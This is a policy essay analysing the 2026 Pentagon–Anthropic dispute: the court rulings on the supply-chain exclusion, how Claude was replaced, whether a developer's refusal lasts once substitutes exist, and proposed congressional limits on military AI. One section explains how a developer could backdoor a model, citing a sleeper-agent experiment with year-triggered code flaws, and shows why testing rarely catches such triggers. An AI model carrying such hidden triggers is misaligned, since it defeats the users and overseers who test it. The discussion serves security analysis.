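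The Pentagon's case is probably weakest on notice. The majority held that the Pentagon promptly told Anthropic about the exclusion and the reasons for it, then gave it a fair opportunity to object. Section 4713 allows the Pentagon to exclude a company before hearing its objections only if the case is urgent. But the Pentagon gave itself up to 180 days to remove Claude, and it controls when a new version goes onto its networks, so it could have given Anthropic two weeks to respond without any obvious extra risk.

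Outside groups and individuals filed 15 briefs supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit and one supporting the Pentagon. Those backing Anthropic included the American Civil Liberties Union, retired military officers, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity. Rozenshtein also filed a brief supporting Anthropic. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute filed the one supporting the Pentagon.

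### Whether the military can trust a supplier that might change the model

The Pentagon's best argument is that Anthropic could change the next version of Claude in ways the Pentagon might not detect. Suppose the ministry in the earlier examples uses a model to sort satellite images and receives a new version from the developer twice a year. The ministry can test each version, but it cannot read the weights the way an engineer reads ordinary code. A developer that disapproved of the ministry's operations could train the model to miss vehicles in one region, and the ministry might not notice.

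This is technically possible. In January 2024 Anthropic's own researchers published an experiment in which they trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour from the largest models. Ordinary testing could easily miss something similar. If a hidden behaviour appeared in one realistic prompt in a million, 3,000 test prompts would have only a 0.3% chance of triggering it:

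1 − (1 − 0.000001)^3,000 ≈ 0.003

The Pentagon can have a problem with Claude even if Anthropic is honest. The D.C. Circuit majority described how the company trains Claude on a written constitution, and quoted Amodei's statement that this gives the model an "identity, character, values, and personality". A commander may reasonably want to know how a model with its own values will respond to a lawful but terrible order, and even Anthropic could not answer that for every situation.

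Even if the Pentagon cancelled its own agreement with Anthropic, a contractor could still build Claude into a targeting system. Lin suggested that ordinary procurement rules could deal with subcontractors, but the rule she quoted exempts commercial off-the-shelf products, which might include the standard version of Claude. An exclusion under § 4713 would close that gap, but the Pentagon could also forbid the use of Claude in its contracts.

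Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business. He objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful military uses of a product soldiers depend on, as the America First Policy Institute explained after Lin's ruling. One argument for this view is democratic, since voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. That argument is weaker when the company has offered to stop supplying the military, because it would then control only its own product.

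The larger problem with the government's case is that any developer could hide something in its next model, so the government had to rely on its distrust of Anthropic in particular. Lawfare reports that officials feared "undisclosed guardrails" in Anthropic's products. But Anthropic had disclosed the two restrictions in dispute and argued about them for months, while a company planning sabotage would do better to accept the Pentagon's terms without objecting.

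Trust still matters when a buyer cannot fully inspect a product. If two developers offer equally good models and one objects to some of the army's lawful work, the army can sensibly choose the other. That is a good reason not to renew a contract, but a much weaker reason to label an American company a security risk before giving it a chance to reply, especially when its accusers had misunderstood how its product worked.

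### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider, either before the same three judges or before the full court. As quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the majority had given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without requiring "any evidence of hostility or bad motive". It also argued that Hegseth had skipped the notice Congress required, and that the ruling conflicted with Lin's and with earlier Supreme Court and D.C. Circuit decisions.

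Anthropic warned that American companies now risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The concern extends beyond the Pentagon because the heads of other agencies can also use § 4713. For example, a health agency could try to use it against a software company that refused to remove a privacy setting. The agency would still have to show a national security risk, but the majority's reading makes that easier.

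CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) similarly complains that the ruling makes it harder for technology companies to predict which product restrictions could get them excluded. CCIA, a trade association for these companies, had joined a brief supporting Anthropic.

The full court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted that it would probably rehear the case, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had favoured the executive branch. Three cases are a small sample, and full courts turn down most rehearing requests. But a divided panel and a conflicting ruling from another court make this request stronger than most.

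### What the courts decided

| Government action | Legal position after the two rulings |
|---|---|
| Stop buying a supplier's product by ordinary means | Allowed, and Anthropic did not dispute it |
| Exclude a supplier under § 4713 after it refuses a contract term | Allowed in Anthropic's case, with the request for a rehearing undecided on 20 November |
| Designate Anthropic a supply chain risk under § 3252 for its contract position and public criticism | Unlawful, according to Lin |
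| Forbid military contractors from doing any business with a supplier | Unlawful, and the government conceded that no statute allowed it |
| Have agencies drop a supplier to punish its speech | Unlawful, according to Lin |
| Force a supplier to provide its model without restrictions | No court has decided |

The D.C. Circuit decided that Hegseth had enough evidence of a risk to use his power under § 4713. It did not find that Anthropic had sabotaged anything or planned to. The ruling also does not require the Pentagon to keep excluding Anthropic, so Hegseth could presumably withdraw the exclusion if the two sides agreed on a contract.

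The statutory rulings can both be correct, because "any person" who may "manipulate" a product is a wider category than "an adversary" who may "subvert" a system. The constitutional rulings are harder to reconcile, although the courts were reviewing different measures. The Ninth Circuit may have to consider some of the same questions, because the government appealed Lin's preliminary injunction there in April. Both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

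Neither case settles how far the government can go to get a model that its developer refuses to supply. In the California case, Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act came up only as evidence that he did not really consider Anthropic a danger. Lin had no order under that act to review, so she did not decide whether he could have forced the company to supply the government.

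## Whether refusal matters when another supplier will agree

The Pentagon could buy other models, so it never had to find out whether it could force Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. By early October 2026 it had stopped using Anthropic's tools and moved the work to competitors, according to *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), a BBC story published by Prensa Libre. Anthropic had kept its prohibitions on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but they did not apply to the models the Pentagon now used.

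A week before Hegseth's deadline, Rozenshtein (2026) had predicted roughly this in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*. If Anthropic held firm, he wrote, the government would "simply get unconstrained AI from someone else".

### The substitute argument

Rozenshtein's prediction belongs to a broader argument against relying on developers' restrictions:

1. A refusal prevents a use only while the government has no substitute, meaning another model good enough for the purpose.
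2. A substitute is usually on sale already, or appears within months.
3. Where no substitute exists, the government has the strongest reason to compel the developer.
4. Therefore a developer's restriction prevents the use only briefly.

The argument concerns only what a refusal prevents. A developer may also refuse because it doesn't want to take part, and that reason is just as strong when another supplier will agree. A doctor might likewise refuse to assist at an execution that will go ahead anyway.

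Premise 3 is also weaker than it looks, because a government with a strong reason to compel a developer may still lose in court or decide not to try.

### How long a restriction holds

A simple piece of bookkeeping makes the argument easier to test. Count three times in months from the refusal. S is the time until the government has a substitute working, C the time until it gets the model by legal order, and G the time until the developer gives way. Then:

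time the restriction holds = min(S, C, G)

The formula predicts nothing by itself, but anyone who uses it has to say which of the three events will come first and why.

Suppose the ministry from the earlier examples wants to search every citizen's phone records, and its supplier refuses. Two rivals already sell equally good models and accept any lawful use. The ministry needs one month to sign a contract, two to approve the new model for its classified network and one to connect it to the records, so S is 4. The law lets the ministry compel a supplier only if nobody else can meet the need, and the developer would rather lose the contract than give way. The restriction therefore holds for four months. If a rival's model were already running on the network, the restriction would hold only for the month needed to connect that model to the records.

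Now suppose the ministry wants to break into a foreign power grid, and only one developer has a model that can do it. The ministry already runs that model, but the developer forbids this use. A rival will match the model in four months and accept the work. The ministry will then need another four months to install the rival's model, so S is 8. The ministry issues an order after one month, and the developer has to comply a month later unless a court pauses the order for a year. Again, the developer won't give way voluntarily.

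| | Phone records, with rivals on sale | Power grid, with one capable developer |
|---|---|---|
| Substitute working (S) | 4 months | 8 months |
| Compelled access (C) | Never | 2 months, or 14 if a court pauses the order |
| Developer gives way (G) | Never | Never |
| Restriction holds for | 4 months | 2 months, or 8 if a court pauses the order |

If the court is equally likely to pause the order or let it stand, the power grid restriction holds for five months on average.

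The example shows a tension between premises 2 and 3. Compulsion gains the ministry S − C months, which is six here. If the rival needed only one month to catch up, S would be 5 and compulsion would gain three months. The faster substitutes appear, the less a government gains from a legal fight. Compulsion is most attractive when one developer is far ahead, and such leads are rare among the released models of 2026.

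### How the Pentagon replaced Claude

In early 2026 the Pentagon's position was uncomfortably close to the power grid case. Until shortly before the dispute peaked, Claude was the only AI model authorised in classified settings, according to *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026). Michael said on a podcast that Anthropic's question about the Maduro raid made him wonder what would happen if a guardrail stopped the software during the next operation. When he raised this with Hegseth, the leadership realised how dependent it was on one supplier "without another alternative".

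Scientific American reported that OpenAI announced a replacement deal within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. Getting the replacement into use took much longer. In mid-March, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month even to start moving off the Anthropic products in use for operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System* (Endrias and Rozenshtein, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the military had used Claude in strikes on Iran hours after the president banned it.

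The Pentagon looked widely for alternatives to Anthropic. Stone (2026) reported in *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* that generals were calling small defence start-ups by April. In May, eight larger companies agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. On 10 September, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved off Anthropic. Maven, the Palantir platform that the military uses to analyse intelligence and select targets, had switched "months ago" (Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

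The removal finished about a month after the department's deadline and a little over seven months after the president's order. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean account of the BBC story, attributes the delay to the number of systems that contained Claude.

Premise 2 is therefore well supported, though the catch-up lag had little to do with it. Rival models were already on sale, and approving them and rebuilding systems around them took most of the seven months. The next refusal will probably cause a shorter delay. Michael told the podcast he wanted every supplier on "the same exact terms because I need redundancy". Several models are already on the classified networks, so the Pentagon could move much of the work from one to another without starting again.

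It is harder to say whether the replacements are as good. Michael told reporters that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found xAI's Grok "way faster than both", but he had led the case for excluding Anthropic and was unlikely to say otherwise. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems. The official blamed the difference on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform, which didn't allow agents or connect to an inbox, and those limits would have slowed Claude too.

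A bigger gap is the lack of public evidence that the Pentagon has obtained either of the two uses Anthropic forbade from another supplier. Anthropic said its restrictions had "not affected a single government mission to date". If that is true, nearly everything the Pentagon moved to other suppliers was work that Anthropic had been willing to support. OpenAI's contract also rules out deliberate surveillance of Americans, so OpenAI can replace Claude in general but not for that purpose. xAI apparently set no such limits, and the Pentagon can probably get either use from some supplier.

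### Why nobody compelled access to Mythos

For a time, no other model matched Mythos Preview at hacking. Premise 3 suggests that the government would have put heavy pressure on Anthropic over it, but part of the Pentagon used the model by agreement. On 19 April, twelve days after the model's announcement, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the NSA, which the Pentagon oversees, had access. One source said others in the Pentagon were using it too.

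This is probably because Anthropic hadn't refused. It was offering Mythos for finding and fixing flaws, and at least some of what the government wanted fell within those terms. A government has no reason to compel a willing supplier, even when it has no substitute, so premise 3 should be that a government has most reason to compel when it has no substitute and the developer refuses.

In May, Michael tried to keep the two matters apart. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CTO Says Anthropic Won’t Be DOD Vendor* reports that he said Anthropic would not be a vendor to the department, but that Mythos was a "national security moment" and the government had to use it to secure its systems. He also called Mythos "the first of many", and OpenAI had announced GPT-5.5-Cyber the week before. If that model was good enough for the same work, the government depended on Anthropic alone for about a month. A court fight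 over an order under the Defense Production Act could easily have lasted longer.

The government also obstructed its own access to Mythos. *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 10 June that civilian agencies wanted the model but had no White House guidance on whether they could use it. Two weeks later, parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). In September the administration was still divided over Anthropic, whereas the substitute argument treats the government as one buyer with one aim. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) described a Pentagon official restating the exclusion after the commerce secretary had spoken about the company.

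Hegseth's threat in February to use the Defense Production Act is better evidence for premise 3. He made it when Claude was deeply embedded in classified work and Anthropic was refusing. But he never issued the order, and the Pentagon chose to spend seven months replacing Claude. The Pentagon's dependence on Claude gave it a motive to end that dependence as well as to compel Anthropic.

### What a temporary refusal can achieve

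A temporary restriction can fully prevent a harm that has a deadline. If the ministry wanted the phone records to identify protesters before an election three months away, a four-month restriction would prevent that use. The same restriction would only delay a permanent surveillance programme by four months, but even that delay is worth something, and it gives courts, journalists and legislators time to find out about the programme.

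Anthropic deliberately gave up some of this time, since helping a customer leave shortens S. Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reported that Amodei wanted to avoid soldiers being "deprived of important tools in the middle of major combat operations" and offered the Pentagon a smooth transition. Anthropic evidently thought the harm of cutting off permitted military work outweighed the benefit of a longer delay.

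A refusal would last longer if several suppliers joined it. If each of k capable suppliers refuses with probability r, and they decide independently, the chance that all of them refuse is:

r^k

If three suppliers each have an 80% chance of refusing and decide independently, the ministry fails to find a willing one 51% of the time. With eight suppliers, it fails 17% of the time. But suppliers watch one another, so one company's refusal could encourage others to refuse, or leave them a contract they can win. In 2026 most suppliers took the contract. "The whole industry agrees", Michael said in May, "except for one".

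An explicit pact might also break antitrust law, because courts are suspicious of competitors that agree on terms for a customer. Even a lawful pact among closed developers would constrain the Pentagon only until an open-weight model was good enough for its needs. The Pentagon would be reluctant to rely on a Chinese model, but the strongest American open-weight model was only about six months behind the frontier in December.

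Anthropic's refusal nevertheless seems to have changed what OpenAI offered. Scientific American describes OpenAI as hastily adding surveillance limits after Altman faced pressure from the public and his own staff. Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior robotics engineer at OpenAI, resigned over the agreement, writing that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation "deserved more deliberation than they got". A refusal can therefore make the substitutes less permissive, an effect missing from the substitute argument.

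Refusal can also make things worse, because when a careful developer withdraws, the work may go to a careless one. Rozenshtein cites a critic who complained that the Pentagon had deployed Grok across classified networks despite its history of biased and harmful answers. In a sworn statement in June, a Pentagon official said Grok had contributed to Maven's work during the Iran war, when US forces sent "over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours" (Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026)). The statement doesn't show how much Grok contributed or whether it made mistakes. But a developer that refuses because its model is unreliable should consider how reliable the next supplier's model is.

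The largest effect of the refusal may be on the law. By 11 March, less than two weeks after the deadline, Senate Democrats were drafting limits on AI in autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, the two subjects of the dispute, according to Axios' *Dems drafting AI guardrails for autonomous weapons, domestic spying* (2026). By the summer, senators had introduced at least six bills on military AI. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) attributes this to growing unease about the administration's changes to Pentagon AI policy, so Anthropic's refusal was not the only cause. Still, senators would have had much less to react to if Anthropic had quietly accepted Hegseth's terms.

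### Whether a company should limit lawful military use

Both sides accept that Anthropic may decline to sell to the Pentagon and that the Pentagon may decline to buy. They disagree about whether a company may sell its model and keep conditions on lawful uses.

The Pentagon objects that such conditions let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command", according to a statement quoted by Michigan Public. Michael called Anthropic's position "undemocratic". In his view, Congress passes laws, agencies follow them, and no company should impose policies "above and beyond what Congress has passed", Lawfare reported. Thayer, of the America First Policy Institute, calls such conditions a "private veto over lawful operations" when the supplier is already embedded in military systems.

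The slow removal of Claude gives Thayer some support, because a customer that needs seven months to leave can't switch suppliers as soon as a war starts. But the Pentagon knew about the restrictions when it signed, and it could have approved a second supplier. Michael himself said that relying on one model had been a mistake whether or not there was a dispute.

Amodei answered the chain-of-command objection by saying that Anthropic's limits "relate to high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making". That is a fair description of the written prohibitions, but it fits less well with Michael's account that the department would have had to phone the company in real time for an exception, which would have put Anthropic very close to an operational decision.

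Anthropic's supporters also argue that "lawful" is a poor guide to what the military should do with AI. Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) pointed out that the Pentagon can already collect information ranging from social media posts to permits for carrying concealed guns, under laws written without AI in mind. Those laws worked partly because nobody could employ enough analysts to study everyone's records, and AI removes that limit without any change in the law.

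Opinio Juris' *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails* (2026) raises a similar worry about war. International humanitarian law, which governs armed conflict, requires forces to distinguish civilians from combatants, take precautions and avoid disproportionate harm. Applying these rules takes judgement, and the article raises doubts about the current administration's approach to them. A clause that permits every lawful use leaves that judgement to the Pentagon's own lawyers.

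Rozenshtein thinks each side is partly right. Companies may choose their customers and their terms, but nobody would want Lockheed Martin to sell the air force an F-35 and then choose its missions. He asks Anthropic's supporters to imagine that there is a different president in 2029 and xAI refuses to let the government use its model to help process asylum claims or enforce civil rights. Many of them would want the government to overrule xAI, or at least to drop it as a supplier.

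The aircraft comparison is a stronger argument against Anthropic's ban on surveillance of citizens than against its ban on autonomous warfare. A manufacturer does tell the air force how fast a plane can safely fly, and the autonomous warfare ban rested partly on Anthropic's view that Claude was not reliable enough. The developer knows more about Claude's reliability than anyone else. How much the state may watch its citizens is a political question on which Anthropic has no special expertise.

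If the Pentagon can replace a supplier within months, both sides also overstate the supplier's power. Calling the supplier's conditions a veto exaggerates what is only a nuisance, and Anthropic can't say that its conditions protect Americans from surveillance for long. The Pentagon's complaint is strongest against a sole supplier it can't replace, but that is also when the public has most to gain from someone being able to refuse.

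Michael and Rozenshtein both point to Congress. Rozenshtein notes that Congress has imposed some reporting duties but has not decided which military uses of AI to allow. This is awkward for Michael's argument, because if companies must accept whatever Congress hasn't forbidden, and Congress has forbidden very little, the Pentagon decides almost everything.

### Rules that would bind every supplier

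A statute still applies after the Pentagon changes suppliers, so it removes S from the formula. It works best if it bans the Pentagon from using any AI model for a given purpose. A law that only banned companies from selling AI for that purpose would not cover an open-weight model that the Pentagon ran itself.

The most advanced proposal in 2026 was in the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, which the Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June. According to Liang, the committee text would require weapons that use AI to let operators supervise them, intervene and take manual control, and to keep records of how they selected targets. It would also bar AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. The Republican majority accepted this language, most of which came from a bill by two Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed.

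A law would also prevent the Pentagon from changing existing limits on its own. The requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force is currently in a Pentagon directive, and on 5 June President Trump told the department to rewrite that directive.

But the Senate text is looser than Anthropic's terms. It broadly endorses autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. Axios' *Dems introduce bill for "responsible" defense AI* (2026) reported that the Coons–Reed bill would require human oversight and manual override only "until AI systems achieve a reliability threshold". Liang found the committee text less specific on domestic surveillance than the other Democratic proposals. Rozenshtein argues that Congress should decide the rules, and anyone who accepts that argument has to accept that Congress may choose rules weaker than Anthropic's.

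Several stand-alone bills go further:

| Sponsor | Main limits on the Pentagon |
|---|---|
| Elissa Slotkin | No AI decision to launch nuclear weapons, no domestic mass surveillance, and no autonomous killing without appropriate human judgement |
| Kirsten Gillibrand | No AI launch of nuclear weapons, no surveillance of Americans, and no use of most fully autonomous weapons |
| Adam Schiff | A clear chain of command for autonomous weapons, and tests with a realistic civilian presence |
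| Mark Kelly | Design, training and testing that keep people in control of force |

The *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026) from Senator Slotkin's office argues that some decisions must stay with people however good AI becomes, which is firmer than requiring AI to meet a reliability threshold. Her bill would also require evidence that AI systems using force make no more errors than trained human operators. Responsible Statecraft quotes a critic who called it misleading to say that such legislation will "prohibit" the military's use of AI. The criticism seems fair for weapons, since terms like "appropriate human judgement" give the Pentagon wide discretion.

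Just Security's comparison of the bills found that none of them fully defines meaningful human control. That omission matters at the pace of the Iran war, when US forces reportedly selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or at least one every 86 seconds. Ten teams working around the clock would have had about 14 minutes each per target. If there had been only one team, a human would have been formally in control but had very little time to disagree with the machine. A statute could limit the number of targets per reviewer, in addition to setting a minimum review time like the proposed five-second rule.

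None of this was law by the summer. The House committee's version of the defence bill would require the Pentagon to update its directive and leave most of the details to the department. Liang thought it uncertain whether Congress would pass the Senate language.

Procurement rules are easier to pass because Congress already tells the Pentagon how to buy things. Rozenshtein suggests that Congress could specify which AI systems the military may buy and what suppliers must, or must not, build into them. The Senate bill that Jim Banks and Gillibrand introduced in October, which would make suppliers report stolen weights, is a small step in this direction. Vincent reported that it would cover companies with Pentagon AI contracts worth $100 million or more and would also make them certify at least every 90 days that what they had told the department was still accurate. The same duties would apply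 to the supplier of any model that replaced Claude, but they would not forbid any use of it.

O'Keefe (2026), in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, proposes a stronger check, which would require the executive branch to get approval from Congress before using advanced AI in the functions most open to abuse. The ministry would then need permission before it searched everyone's phone records, so the check wouldn't depend on someone discovering the programme and suing. But a legislature controlled by the president's party might approve almost anything, and a small committee would probably decide on secret programmes.

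Safeguards built into the surrounding system can also outlast a supplier. When the Pentagon replaced Claude in Maven, it lost whatever reluctance Anthropic had trained into the model, but any logs and approval steps in Maven itself could have stayed. On GenAI.mil, the platform itself stopped the official who spoke to Vincent from building agents with any supplier's model. A platform could also require a judge's authorisation code before searching Americans' records in bulk, or keep a log that only an inspector could delete. The Pentagon controls its own platforms and could remove these features as easily as it replaced Claude, so Congress would have to require them and give someone outside the department the clearance to check that they remain in place.
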